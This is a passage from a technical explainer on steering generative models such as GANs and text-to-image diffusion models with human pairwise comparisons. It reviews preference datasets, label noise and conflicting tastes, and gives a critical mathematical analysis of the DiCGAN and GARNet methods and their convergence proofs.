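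Designers must also decide whether to allow ties. UT Austin researchers allowed them at first when collecting comparisons for *UT Zappos50K*, a set of 50,025 shoe photographs. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, judged which of two shoes was more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable, or called them equal. The researchers suspected that workers often chose "equal" because it was easy, so they gave the 4,612 "equal" pairs to new workers, removed that option and asked for a one-sentence reason. After they discarded unreliable answers, 4,334 pairs had a winner. At least four of five workers agreed with high confidence on 63% of these pairs, close to the 66% in the first round, so people could see a difference in most of the pairs first called equal.

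A real tie shows that two rewards are close. The basic Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for ties, so the designer must drop them, count them as half a win for each sample, or extend the formula. Yao and colleagues use ties to apply their theory to properties that come in degrees. They divide the scale into intervals and treat samples in the same interval as tied, which makes the intervals ordered classes, like the digits.

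### Who does the judging

Much of the evidence that comparisons can steer a GAN comes from stand-ins for people. The two papers by Yao and colleagues obtained their comparisons as follows:

| Preferred samples | Source of the comparisons |
|---|---|
| Small digits | Class labels and a digit classifier |
| Old faces | Class labels and an age classifier, limited to 30,000 queries |
| Antimicrobial genes | A program's predictions, limited to 6,000 queries |
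| Smiling faces | About 500 human comparisons, extended by a ranking network |
| Open, sporty or comfortable shoes | 4,085 to 4,483 human comparisons per attribute, extended by a ranking network |

To extend the shoe comparisons, Yao and colleagues trained a network on the human answers, used it to score all the photographs, and formed new pairs from the scores. The new pairs add no information from people, and they can carry over the network's errors, such as wrongly associating thick soles with comfort. Yao and colleagues also measured success with a ranking network trained on the given comparisons, so a high comfort score means that a network rates the generated shoes as comfortable, but shoppers may not agree.

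The human comparisons of shoes were cheap, mainly because the pay was low. According to UT Austin's *Mechanical Turk* page, workers earned 15 cents, or about $1.80 an hour, for answering 40 questions in about five minutes. Even with five workers answering each question, the first 12,000 questions cost about $225 before fees.

In biology and chemistry, a laboratory measurement can replace the judge. *De Novo Molecular Design Enabled by Direct Preference Optimization and Curriculum Learning* (2025) describes how ProteinDPO, a model for designing stable proteins, was trained on pairs built from experimental data. Experts can also judge molecules. In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025), experts ranked candidate drugs for one protein target, and the researchers converted the rankings into pairs. A model fitted to these pairs predicted unseen choices well,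 but it used four properties, such as binding strength and molecular weight, and it chose among candidates, which is easier than steering a generator.

### The large image datasets

Far more human comparisons exist for text-to-image generators, which draw an image from a written description called a prompt. People usually compare two images made from the same prompt. In *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), users of a web application compared images made from their own prompts, so each judge knew what the image was supposed to show. The first published experiments with this dataset used 583,747 training examples. Its second version has 851,293 pairs, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

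Other projects recruited annotators. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) gathered 798,090 choices and selected its prompts and images to reduce bias. Ma and colleagues extended that dataset with newer generators and stricter screening. Annotators first had to answer correctly on at least 16 of 20 pairs that professional artists had judged. Between nine and 19 people then judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. They also took choices from users of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four images per prompt. Picking one of the four yields three pairs but doesn't rank the other three images against each other.

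*HPSv3++* instead draws every pair from a single recent generator. It argues that pairs from generators of very different quality may encourage reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the images get worse. Annotators judged separately how well an image followed its prompt and how good it looked. The researchers then discarded a human judgement if both a vision-language model and an older reward model disagreed with it. This removed nearly a third of about 309,000 judgements, possibly including some that could have corrected the older model's mistakes. The test pairs went through the same filter, so the new reward model's accuracy on them is probably higher than it would be on unfiltered human choices.

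| Dataset | Comparisons | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| *ImageReward* | 136,892 | Annotators ranking lists |
| *Pick-a-Pic*, version 2 | 851,293 | Users judging images for their own prompts |
| *Human Preference Score v2* | 798,090 | Recruited annotators |
| Ma and colleagues | 1.17 million | Screened annotators and Midjourney users |
| *HPSv3++* | 212,000 | Annotators, followed by an automatic filter |

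These datasets capture broad tastes in images, so they would not help someone who wants more zeros. They are also expensive to replace when generators improve, and some projects now look for substitutes. *PosterReward* (2026), which scores graphic designs, collects its preferences from AI judges. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) pairs each image with a matching and a mismatched caption, which teaches a generator to follow prompts but teaches it little about taste.

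Other methods learn from good examples alone. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) uses real images in place of hand-labelled pairs, and *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) uses images with the qualities the user wants. The digit user would supply a set of zeros. This works if the user can recognise a good example without comparing it to anything, which is often difficult.

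### Wrong answers

Wang and colleagues tested how much random errors in the comparisons matter. For each prompt, their generator produced eight images, and a reward model compared every pair. Each image's reward was its win rate against the other seven. In one training run, they flipped each outcome with 10% probability. The scores below come from three tests of how well images match their prompts.

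| Training | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 48.17 | 62.92 |
| 10% of outcomes flipped | 67.92 | 51.03 | 70.12 |
| No outcomes flipped | 69.46 | 51.85 | 70.53 |

The noisy run kept between 78% and 95% of the improvement. The arithmetic of win rates helps explain why. If an image's win rate is $w$ without errors, flipping outcomes with probability $p$ changes its expected value to

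$$(1-p)\,w + p\,(1-w) = p + (1-2p)\,w.$$

With $p = 0.1$, this is $0.1 + 0.8w$. The differences between images shrink by a fifth, but their expected order stays the same. The training method then divides by the spread of win rates within the group, which largely undoes the shrinkage.

The test is easier than real data because the flips were independent and equally likely for every kind of image. A person who mistakes sloppy sixes for zeros makes the same error every time, and averaging won't remove it. Wang and colleagues chose a 10% flip rate to roughly match typical human disagreement about images, but disagreement can be much higher. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% in their own data and 59.9% in the dataset they extended. Some of the difference may come from how they selected annotators rather than from more uniform tastes.

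The same errors make methods that fit a reward favor zeros less strongly. If the digit user's answers were wrong 10% of the time, zeros would beat other digits in 90% of comparisons, and the fitted reward gap would be 2.20 instead of infinite. A tilt with $\beta = 1$ would then produce about 50% zeros.

Asking several people reduces independent errors. If each person is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of five is wrong about 6% of the time, but this takes five times as many judgments. Keeping the individual votes is better than keeping only the winner, since a 4–1 vote and a 5–0 vote imply different reward gaps.

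### Opposed tastes

A majority vote is less helpful when people want different things. Suppose 60% of users always choose a zero over another digit and 40% always choose the other digit. If everyone answers equally often, zeros win 60% of the pooled comparisons. The fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, and a tilt with $\beta = 1$ raises the share of zeros only from 9.9% to 14%. This satisfies neither group, since the larger one wanted only zeros and the smaller one wanted none. If the groups were equal in size, the gap would be zero and steering would change nothing. Pooling also gives every answer the same weight, so a few very active users can outweigh everyone else.

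Yao and colleagues tested a milder conflict by training one shoe generator on preferences for both comfortable and open shoes. It avoided shoes that ranked lowest on either attribute, and produced some that were comfortable but fairly closed and others that were open but less comfortable. For directly opposed preferences, such as open and not open, they recommend training separate generators or giving one generator the desired attribute as an input. Both options require knowing which group made each comparison.

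Recording who made each comparison takes little effort and makes it possible to model users separately later. *Pick-a-Pic* keeps anonymous user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used these to fit separate rewards for the 631 users with the most comparisons. That study held out 50 pairs per user for testing, so the evaluation alone needed more comparisons than many casual users would make.

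### Choosing which pairs to ask about

An answer is most informative when the current model cannot predict it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answer to an even choice carries one bit of information, while the answer to a choice predicted with 99% confidence carries only 0.08 bits. Choosing pairs at random wastes many questions, especially when the preferred subset is rare. But always asking about the closest pairs is wasteful too, because the user has no real preference in some of them and will answer mostly by chance. The most useful questions are those where the model's prediction is uncertain because it lacks data.

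The shoe researchers chose most of their pairs in advance from the same category and gender because, as UT Austin explains, a shopper is more likely to be deciding between two similar running shoes than between a high heel and a slipper. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted pairs into easy, medium and hard by the gap between their reward model's scores, then selected about 4,000 across all three levels. The same scores decided the winner of each pair, so the hard pairs are the most likely to have the wrong winner. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) create informative pairs instead of searching for them. Their system writes a critique of a generated image, turns the critique into editing instructions, and pairs the original with the edited version.

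Reductions in the number of human judgements are harder to establish. *SPROUT* (2026) predicts which prompts will be most useful for training, but it does so to reduce the work of generating and scoring images. Bai and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use automated judgements for their pairs, so their results do not show how many fewer questions a person would have to answer.

Asking fewer questions would not necessarily mean less work, either, because hard questions can take longer. In UT Austin's first round, a shoe comparison took about 7.5 seconds and cost 0.4 cents per worker. The second round reused the pairs that workers had called equal, and each comparison took 35 seconds and cost 1.5 cents, although some of the extra time went into writing a reason for the answer. At those prices, a method that halved the number of questions by asking only hard ones would nearly double the cost.

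## Adding comparisons to a GAN's critic

A GAN's generator learns from the critic's scores, not directly from the training data, so changing those scores changes what it generates. Differential-Critic GAN (DiCGAN) steers a Wasserstein GAN by training the critic on the user's comparisons as well as on real and generated samples. It leaves the generator's objective unchanged. Yao and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed journal in 2024.

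### The ranking loss

Suppose the user preferred $x_1$ to $x_2$. DiCGAN adds a penalty, called a ranking loss, unless the critic scores $x_1$ higher than $x_2$ by at least a margin $m$:

$$h(x_1,x_2) = \max\big(0,\; m-(D(x_1)-D(x_2))\big).$$

Yao and colleagues set $m$ to 1. If the critic scores a zero at 1.5 and a seven at 0.2, the zero leads by 1.3, so there is no penalty. If the zero leads by only 0.4, the penalty is 0.6. If the seven leads by 0.4, the penalty is 1.4.

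The critic's objective is the usual Wasserstein gap minus $\lambda$ times the average penalty over the set of comparisons $S$:

$$\max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[D(x)] - \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(x_1,x_2)\in S} h(x_1,x_2).$$

The generator still maximises the average score of its samples. Yao and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 and chose 1 because it worked well on every dataset.

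This loss uses the answers differently from the Bradley-Terry model. The penalty disappears once the lead reaches the margin, so a user who never errs does not push the scores apart without limit. However, the loss also ignores how consistently the user chooses. If the user picks the zero with probability $p$ and the zero leads by $g$, the expected penalty for $g$ between −1 and 1 is

$$p(1-g)+(1-p)(1+g) = 1+(1-2p)\,g.$$

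For any $p$ above one half, this falls as $g$ rises, reaching its minimum at a lead of 1. The ranking loss on its own therefore leads to the same scores whether the user picks the zero 60% or 95% of the time.

### One critic for realism and preference

Without the ranking loss, a critic can give the preferred samples the lowest scores of all the real data. Yao and colleagues showed this with points on two noisy circles, one inside the other. The user preferred the inner circle. They held the generated points fixed in a small cluster and trained two critics. The ordinary critic scored the inner circle below the outer one because the inner circle was closer to the generated points, while DiCGAN's critic scored the inner circle higher. When they trained the generators too, the ordinary GAN's generator covered both circles and DiCGAN's covered only the inner one.

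Yao and colleagues treat critic scores as a ranking, an idea they took from the relativistic GAN, which trains on the difference between a real sample's score and a generated one's. In DiCGAN, the Wasserstein term trains the critic to score real digits above generated images, and the ranking loss trains it to score zeros above sevens. Both act on the same score, so an image scores highest if it looks like a real zero.

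A more obvious design would keep the ordinary critic, add a separate network trained on the comparisons, and have the generator maximise the sum of the two scores. A simplified calculation shows why this works less well. Suppose a critic gives every zero the same score, which is $g$ higher than the score of every other digit. Let $\pi$ be the share of zeros in the training data, $s$ their share in the generator's output, and $c$ the fraction of comparisons that pit a zero against another digit. The part of DiCGAN's objective that depends on $g$ is

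$$(\pi-s)\,g - \lambda c\,\max(0,\,m-g).$$

While $s$ lies between $\pi$ and $\pi+\lambda c$, this is largest at $g=m$. Zeros therefore keep their higher score, and generator updates produce more of them. If $s$ exceeds $\pi+\lambda c$, the critic can increase its objective by lowering the score of zeros, and generator updates then produce fewer. The two effects balance at

$$s^* = \pi+\lambda c.$$

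With a separate ranking network, the ordinary critic's objective contains only $(\pi-s)\,g$. Once the generator draws too many zeros, lowering their score increases this objective, and no ranking loss counteracts this. The critic can cancel the ranking network's preference completely, which returns the share to $\pi$. The preference can keep the share away from $\pi$ only if it is larger than the largest score difference the Lipschitz restriction allows, and the critic then no longer controls the proportions.

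An experiment in *Generative Adversarial Ranking Nets* is consistent with this. Yao and colleagues trained a GAN with a discriminator and a separate ranking network that favoured small digits. The GAN's generated digits averaged 4.63, slightly above the training data's average of 4.45. When they used the ranking network without a discriminator, the generator produced meaningless images.

Adding a ranking loss to the generator does not help either. Yao and colleagues penalised the generator unless its images outscored unwanted real ones. This produced only 13.9% zeros with an ordinary critic and 99.4% with DiCGAN's critic, which was no better than DiCGAN without the extra loss. The generator cannot change the critic's score for an unwanted real image, so the extra loss only pushes generated images toward higher scores, which the generator's objective already does.

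### Replacing the training data

The formula $s^*=\pi+\lambda c$ also shows how far the ranking loss alone can move the generator. About 20% of random pairs of different digits contain a zero, so with $\lambda=1$ the share of zeros should settle near $0.099+0.2$, or 30%. Yao's thesis reports 24.0%. The calculation ignores the user's ordering of the other nine digits, but that ordering mattered in practice, as the digits zero to four rose from 51.1% to 87.8% of the output.

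By the same formula, a $\lambda$ of about 4.6 would give 100% zeros. Yao and colleagues argue against such large corrections because the Wasserstein term protects image quality, and because $\lambda$ might need adjusting throughout training. They keep $\lambda$ at 1 and instead change the training data, so that each round of training has to make only a small correction. The full algorithm is as follows:

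1. Start with the training data $X$ and the comparisons $S$.
2. Pretrain the critic and generator on $X$ as an ordinary Wasserstein GAN.
3. Generate $n_g$ new samples.
4. Remove the $n_g$ oldest samples from $X$ and put the new ones in their place.
5. Form a new set of comparisons $S$ from the samples now in $X$.
6. Draw a batch of samples from $X$, a batch of noise and $n_s$ comparisons from $S$, and use them to update the critic. Do this $n_{\text{critic}}$ times.
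7. Update the generator once to raise the critic's scores for its samples.
8. Repeat steps 6 and 7 until the generator has had $n_i$ updates, then return to step 3. Stop when training converges.

The settings varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Samples replaced per round | Generator updates per round | Comparisons per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 50,000 of 50,000 | 200 | 25 |
| Faces | 1,000 of 30,000 | 1,000 | 64 |
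| Faces, with StyleGAN | 30,000 of 30,000 | 500 | 64 |
| Genes | 500 of 2,000 | 31 | 64 |

In the digit run, each round replaces the entire training set, so the first replacement discards every handwritten digit before the ranking loss has had any effect. From then on, the critic's "real" images are the generator's earlier output. Whether the zeros stay legible and varied depends on how well the pretrained generator learned them and how well each later round copies the one before.

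Step 4 adds all the new samples, good and bad, to the training data, so it requires no judgement from the user. The user's judgement is used in step 5.

Replacement makes the steering accelerate. In the digit run, zeros made up 16.1% of the output after 200 generator updates, 28.2% after 400, 95.8% after 1,000 and 99.9% after 2,000. As the training data fill with zeros, $\pi$ rises, and the fraction of comparisons that involve a zero also rises at first. If each round ran until the share of zeros settled, the formula would give shares of about 30%, 78% and 100% after the first, second and third rounds.

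Replacement alone does not steer the generator. When Yao and colleagues kept the replacement but set $\lambda$ to 0, the share of zeros ended at 9.1%, close to the original 9.9%.

### Does it converge?

Yao and colleagues offer a proof that the generator's distribution converges to $p_d$, the distribution of the preferred subset. They begin with the case where the training data are already close to $p_d$. They assume that, with enough comparisons and a suitable $\lambda$, the critic becomes the user's hidden score function $f$. Only preferred samples then score highly, so the generator learns to produce them.

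However, the critic also has to separate real samples from generated ones, and the Wasserstein term lowers the score of anything the generator draws too often. The trained critics did give preferred samples higher scores on average, but the leads were uneven:

| Dataset | Average score, preferred | Average score, others |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Faces | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Genes | 8.9 | 8.1 |

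Yao and colleagues report that all three differences are statistically significant. But with thousands of samples, even a small difference in averages would be significant, and the averages do not show how often the critic ranks a pair correctly. On faces, the average lead was half the required margin, so the average penalty on random pairs of an old and a young face was still at least 0.5.

Even if the critic were identical to $f$, the generator might not learn the right distribution, because maximising $f$ alone does not keep the samples varied. The Wasserstein term has to do that, but the proof does not show that it also preserves the proportions of different kinds of zeros.

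The next part of the proof calculates how far one round moves the generator. Let $\xi_d$ and $\xi_u$ be the critic's average scores for preferred and unwanted samples. If the generator's distribution equals $p_d$, its average score exceeds that of the training data by

$$\delta = \alpha(\xi_d-\xi_u),$$

where $\alpha$ is the unwanted share of the training data. Yao and colleagues treat $\delta$ as the distance covered in each round. If the initial distance is $T_0$, they conclude that $T_0-k\delta$ remains after $k$ rounds, and that the generator reaches $p_d$ after $T_0/\delta$ rounds, rounded up.

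This reasoning has two problems. First, the formula for $\delta$ assumes that the generator has already reached $p_d$, so $\delta$ is the whole distance from the training data to $p_d$. If one round could cover that distance, no further rounds would be needed. Second, the proof derives the formula for a very small $\alpha$ but applies it to cases like the digits, where $\alpha$ is 0.901.

Second, $\delta$ shrinks as the share of zeros in the training data grows. Using the digit critic's same scores throughout, $\delta$ is $0.901\times1.3$, or 1.17, at the start, 0.65 when half the data are zeros, and 0.13 when 90% are. Subtracting a fixed $\delta$ each round therefore overstates the progress of later rounds.

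Yao and colleagues also argue more generally that if every round brings the training data closer to $p_d$, the distance approaches zero. They rely on the monotone convergence theorem, which guarantees only that a distance that keeps falling and cannot be negative approaches some limit. That limit can be above zero. For example, suppose successive rounds remove a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on of the remaining distance. Then 3/4 of the original distance remains after the first round, 2/3 after the second and 5/8 after the third, and the distance never drops below half its original value.

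The formula $s^*=\pi+\lambda c$ supports the weaker conclusion that each round can raise the share of zeros as long as the training data contain both zeros and other digits. Random comparisons will then include some between the two, which makes $\lambda c$ positive. If every round reaches its balance point, the share rises to 100%. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when there are only a few preferred examples. The zeros can also become less varied. If the generator stops drawing slanted zeros in one round and the next replacement removes the remaining ones from the training data, later rounds have no examples from which to relearn them.

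### Four rival methods

Yao and colleagues compared DiCGAN with four other ways of producing the preferred subset:

- **Selection** trains an ordinary Wasserstein GAN on the preferred samples alone.
- **Conditioning** trains a GAN on all the data, with a label that marks each sample as preferred or not. At generation time, the user asks for the preferred label.
- **Classifier fine-tuning** first trains a GAN on all the data, then adjusts the generator until a classifier recognises its output as preferred.
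- **Feedback GAN** retrains a GAN on those of its own samples that score well.

*Feedback GAN (FBGAN) for DNA* (Gupta and Zou, 2018) presents the last of these methods, which was designed for genes. Once per epoch, or pass through the training data, the generator produces a batch of sequences and a separate program, the analyzer, scores them. The best sequences replace the oldest ones in the training data, and the GAN then trains as usual. The analyzer only has to return a score, so it need not be a neural network. In one experiment, Gupta and Zou used an existing web server that predicts a protein's shape, and they suggest that a scientist could do the scoring instead by running laboratory tests.

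Feedback GAN and DiCGAN both replace old training data with generated samples. Feedback GAN adds only the samples the analyzer accepts, while DiCGAN adds all of them and relies on the critic to steer the next round. Feedback GAN's critic gets information about the preference only through the samples in its training data.

On digits, where zeros were the desired output and thousands of them were available, selection produced 97.3% zeros, conditioning 95.0%, and the other three methods 100%. But the zeros from classifier fine-tuning looked much alike, because nothing in that stage of training rewards variety.

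Yao and colleagues ran a harder test on faces, using CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 photographs of celebrities, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The preferred subset was the 6,632 faces (22.1%) labeled as old. The researchers allowed 30,000 queries to an age classifier to label generated faces. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using features from an image-recognition network; lower is better.

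| Method | Old faces | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 22.1% | – |
| Selection | 76.0% | 115.4 |
| Conditioning | 8.3% | 79.7 |
| Feedback GAN | 24.7% | 51.6 |
| Classifier fine-tuning | 99.7% | 107.1 |
| DiCGAN | 33.4% | 49.7 |
| DiCGAN with StyleGAN | 57.0% | 36.5 |

Selection and classifier fine-tuning have the highest shares, but their faces are so blurred that Yao and colleagues do not consider the percentages meaningful. They attribute the blur in the selection method to the small number of old faces. DiCGAN's old faces were sharper, and a search for the nearest training images found similar faces but no copies.

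The conditional GAN generated only 8.3% old faces, whereas one that ignored its labels would generate about 22%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the young majority dominated training. That could explain a share near 22%, but not one far below it, so the result may reflect a training run that went wrong more than a limit of conditioning.

With the same network design as its rivals, DiCGAN raised the share of old faces by a modest 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for Feedback GAN, at nearly the same FID. Yao and colleagues kept the number of replacements low because this design drew faces poorly, and each replacement put its flawed faces into the training data. With StyleGAN, a more advanced design, they could replace the data more often. The share of old faces rose from 27.7% after 4,000 updates to 57.0% after 14,000, and was still rising by more than five points every 2,000 updates when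 the run ended.

However, they did not give the other methods the same upgrade, so the last row of the table does not show how much of the improvement came from DiCGAN. They also do not state which real images they used to calculate FID. If they used all 30,000 faces, even perfect pictures of old people would get a worse score for leaving out the young ones. If they used only old faces, a low FID would partly reflect a higher share of old faces. The large gaps in the table match how the images look, but the gap of 1.9 between DiCGAN and Feedback GAN is too small to show which generates better faces.

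### Working with few queries

DiCGAN's clearest advantage over Feedback GAN appears when judgements are scarce, as in the digit test with 5,000 queries, where DiCGAN produced 99.7% zeros and Feedback GAN 10.3%. Feedback GAN's result is about what one would expect from that budget. It normally used the classifier to label 50,000 images per epoch and kept the half with the smallest digits. With 5,000 labels, it can replace only 2,500 of the 50,000 training images. About 500 of the labelled images would be zeros, so zeros would make up a fifth of the replacements. The share of zeros in the training data would then rise from 9.9% to about 10.4%, and a generator that copied those data would produce about the same share.

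DiCGAN gets more from each label, because what the critic learns from the resulting pairs affects its scores for unlabelled images. Generated images can also enter the training set without labels. But the test against Feedback GAN was not quite even, because the limit applied only to generated images. DiCGAN also used comparisons between training images, and Feedback GAN has no step that uses them.

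Yao and colleagues repeated the test with limits of up to 500,000 queries, and Feedback GAN narrowed the gap as the limit rose. In the full run, without a limit, it produced 100% zeros. But in *Generative Adversarial Ranking Nets*, they found that Feedback GAN's zeros were all identical, because selecting only by rank does nothing to keep the images varied. On shoes, its images were very poor, with FIDs between 254 and 431 for the three attributes.

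DiCGAN had a similar advantage in the gene experiment. A gene counted as preferred if an analyzer gave it a probability above 0.8 of coding for an antimicrobial peptide. Yao and colleagues pretrained both methods on 3,655 genes, continued with 2,000, and allowed 6,000 queries to the analyzer.

| Method | Preferred genes | Valid genes |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback GAN | 29.0% | 57.8% |
| DiCGAN | 98.8% | 67.0% |

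A valid gene begins with the standard three-letter start code, continues in complete groups of three letters, and ends with one of three stop codes. A sequence without this structure is not a usable gene, whatever the analyzer predicts. Of DiCGAN's sequences, 98.8% passed the analyzer but only 67.0% were valid, so at least 31.8% passed without being valid and at most 67.0% are useful.

The same analyzer supplied the comparisons and graded the result, so the 98.8% partly measures how well the generator learned the analyzer's errors. Gupta and Zou found that their analyzer classified 84.2% of test sequences correctly. The proteins from DiCGAN's genes also became more similar to known antimicrobial peptides, measured by the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. The proteins from Feedback GAN's genes did not become more similar under the same query limit. This measure does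 not use the analyzer, so it gives some independent support for DiCGAN's result.

Gupta and Zou obtained much better results from Feedback GAN with more feedback. After 60 epochs, the analyzer gave nearly all the generated genes a probability above 0.99, and 93.3% were valid, up from 77.1% before feedback began. The generated proteins also differed from one another more than known antimicrobial peptides do, so the method does not always collapse to a single output. DiCGAN needs fewer queries but has not produced better genes.

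### Counting the judgements

DiCGAN used 95,300 pairs in the full digit run. Yao and colleagues count 202 million for Feedback GAN, about 2,100 times as many, but these are pairs implied by labels on single images, not individual judgements. The researchers calculated the figure by multiplying the number of desired images in each epoch by the number of undesired ones.

The total number of pairs is also hard to reproduce. If 9.9% of the 50,000 images generated in an epoch are zeros, the labels give 223 million pairs for that epoch alone, more than the total reported for the entire run.

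DiCGAN's count of comparisons may be too low. It includes 25 per generator update, but the printed algorithm draws 25 for each of the five critic updates before every generator update. If no comparisons were repeated, the true number would be five times as high, or about 477,000.

The difference is much smaller when measured by the number of answers a person would have to give. One round of DiCGAN on digits takes 1,000 critic batches of 50 images, the same amount of data as one epoch of Feedback GAN. For that much data, Feedback GAN needs 50,000 labels, while DiCGAN needs 5,000 comparisons by Yao and colleagues' count, or up to 25,000 by the printed algorithm. DiCGAN therefore needs two to ten times fewer answers per round, and it also reached a high share of zeros in fewer epochs.

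Even at the lower count, training has to pause every round while someone judges the new images. Yao writes in the thesis that reaching the preferred distribution in many steps "leads to costly annotation on generated samples". Yao gives this as the reason for developing a method that uses only comparisons made before training.

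## Training a generator to win a ranking

Yao and colleagues developed Generative Adversarial Ranking Nets (GARNet) to avoid judging generated images. GARNet leaves the training data unchanged and replaces the GAN's discriminator with a ranker, a network that scores each image and learns from ranked lists. The generator learns to produce images that the ranker puts first.

### Two opposite orders

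Suppose a user has ranked four digits as 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 9. Each training step adds one generated image, $x_g$, to a list like this one. The ranker and the generator then train toward different orders:

$$\text{ranker:}\quad s_1 \succ s_2 \succ \dots \succ s_l \succ x_g$$

$$\text{generator:}\quad x_g \succ s_1 \succ s_2 \succ \dots \succ s_l$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_l$ are the real images, from best to worst.

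To turn an order into a loss, the designer gives each position a target score. In the ranker's order, the generated image gets 0, the last real image gets 10, and each real image gets $d$ more than the one below it. With $d=1$, the targets for the example are 13, 12, 11, 10 and 0. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their sum, giving shares of 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% and almost nothing. One can read each share as the probability that the image comes first.

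If $t_i$ is the target share of image $i$ and $p_i$ is the share that the ranker's current scores give it, the loss is the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_i t_i \log p_i.$$

This listwise loss comes from ListNet, a 2007 method for learning to rank. In the example, a ranker that matches every target has the lowest possible loss, 0.95. If it gives the generated image a score of 13, the same as the best real image, instead of 0, the loss rises to 1.44.

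Lowering the loss pushes each score up or down in proportion to $t_i - p_i$. In the ranker's order, the generated image's target share is almost zero, so ranker updates push its score down. In the generator's order, the target scores are 5 apart, which gives the generated image a target share of 99.3%. Generator updates therefore push its score up by changing the image, with the ranker held fixed.

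The ranker's order puts even a flawless generated zero below a real nine. The ranker still works because it scores each image using only the image itself, not its source. If generated zeros look like real ones, the real zeros push the score of such images up while the generated zeros push it down. The downward push is strongest on the images the generator produces most often. If the generator repeats one slanted zero, that zero's score falls, and the generator can score higher by producing other zeros. A single network can therefore steer the generator toward the user's preference while keeping the images realistic and varied.

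### The spacing sets the mixture

Consider full lists, each with one sample from every class. With $T$ classes and a spacing of $d$, the class in position $i$ has a target share of

$$q_i = \frac{e^{-(i-1)d}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{-(j-1)d}},$$

ignoring the tiny share of the generated image. Yao and colleagues argue that the generator converges to a mixture of the classes with these weights, $p_u = \sum_i q_i\,p_i$, where $p_i$ is now the distribution of class $i$. For ten digits, with smaller ones preferred, the weights are:

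| Spacing $d$ | Zeros | Ones | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 14% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 24% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 63% | 23% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

The weights do not depend on how common each class is in the data, because every full list contains exactly one sample of each. The earlier tilt, with ten equally common digits and $\beta=1$, also produced 63% zeros, but its result depends on class frequencies. If zeros make up 1% of the data and the other digits 11% each, the same tilt produces about 14% zeros, while GARNet's target stays at 63%. With GARNet, the designer can therefore choose the preferred class's share without estimating how rare that class is.

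Equal spacing lets one number, $d$, set the weights for lists of any length. But the designer cannot set each class's weight separately, so a mixture of half zeros and half ones, for instance, is impossible.

When Yao and colleagues trained on full lists of digits at the four spacings in the table, the proportions of generated digits nearly matched the weights. They also found a close match for faces, which a ranking network had sorted into five equal groups by how much they smiled. But because the face groups were equal and the ten digits are about equally common, neither test shows whether the proportions would still match the weights if class sizes differed widely. A later experiment with about 25 images of the preferred digit is more relevant to that question.

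### The argument for convergence

The proof extends a result about relativistic GANs from *On Relativistic f-Divergences* (2019). The result applies to any concave function $f$ (one whose slope never increases) that satisfies $f(0)=0$, has a nonzero slope at 0, and reaches a positive maximum at some positive input. For such a function, the largest average of $f(\text{real score} - \text{generated score})$ that any scoring function can achieve is, up to a constant factor, a divergence between the real and generated distributions. A divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

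Yao and colleagues replace the single real score with a weighted average over the list:

$$D_f(p_u, p_\theta) = \max_R\; \mathbb{E}\left[f\Big(\sum_i q_i R(s_i) - R(x_g)\Big)\right].$$

They show in three steps that this is also a divergence:

1. It cannot be negative, because a ranker that gives every image the same score achieves $f(0)=0$.
2. If the generator already matches $p_u$, the difference inside $f$ averages zero for any ranker. For a concave function, the average of $f$ cannot exceed $f$ of the average, so the maximum is zero.
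3. If the distributions differ, some set of images has a higher probability under $p_u$ than under the generator. Call these probabilities $u$ and $v$. A ranker can give images in that set a small score $\delta$ and all others zero. The average of $f$ is then at least about $f'(0)\,\delta\,(u-v)$, which is positive.

Suppose zeros have a target share of 63% but make up only 10% of the output. The ranker can detect the difference by scoring zeros slightly higher. To reduce the divergence to zero, the generator has to match the whole mixture, including the variety within each class.

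GARNet does not train on this formula directly, because Yao and colleagues found that it gave the generator too weak a signal. They connect it to the listwise loss by writing $z$ for the difference inside $f$. With the generated image's target share rounded to zero, the loss becomes

$$L = \log\big(e^{-z}+c\big), \qquad c = \sum_j e^{R(s_j)-\sum_i q_i R(s_i)}.$$

If $c$ is constant, minimising $L$ is the same as maximising a function $f$ of the required kind. Yao and colleagues treat $c$ as constant, arguing that a ranker near its optimum spaces the real scores exactly $d$ apart.

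This is the weakest step, because the same optimum requires the generated image to score at least 10 below every real image. Once the generator draws convincing zeros, a ranker that sees only the image cannot score them that far below real zeros.

A two-class case shows why this matters. Let the target weights be 60% and 40%, and suppose the ranker can no longer tell generated images from real ones. The generator stops shifting between the classes only when both have the same score. Each list then contains one real image from each class and one generated image, all with equal scores, so each has a share of one third. For the ranker to leave the scores unchanged, images of the preferred class must hold 60% of the share on average. The real one supplies 33.3 percentage points, and the generated images must supply the other 26.7. This requires 80% of generated images to belong to the preferred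 class, instead of the 60% the theorem gives.

For ten digits with a spacing of 0.1, the same reasoning gives 44% zeros, while the theorem gives 15%. The experimental result was close to the theorem's. The measured proportions therefore support the weights better than the proof does, and the trained networks evidently did not reach the balance in this idealised calculation.

### Shorter lists

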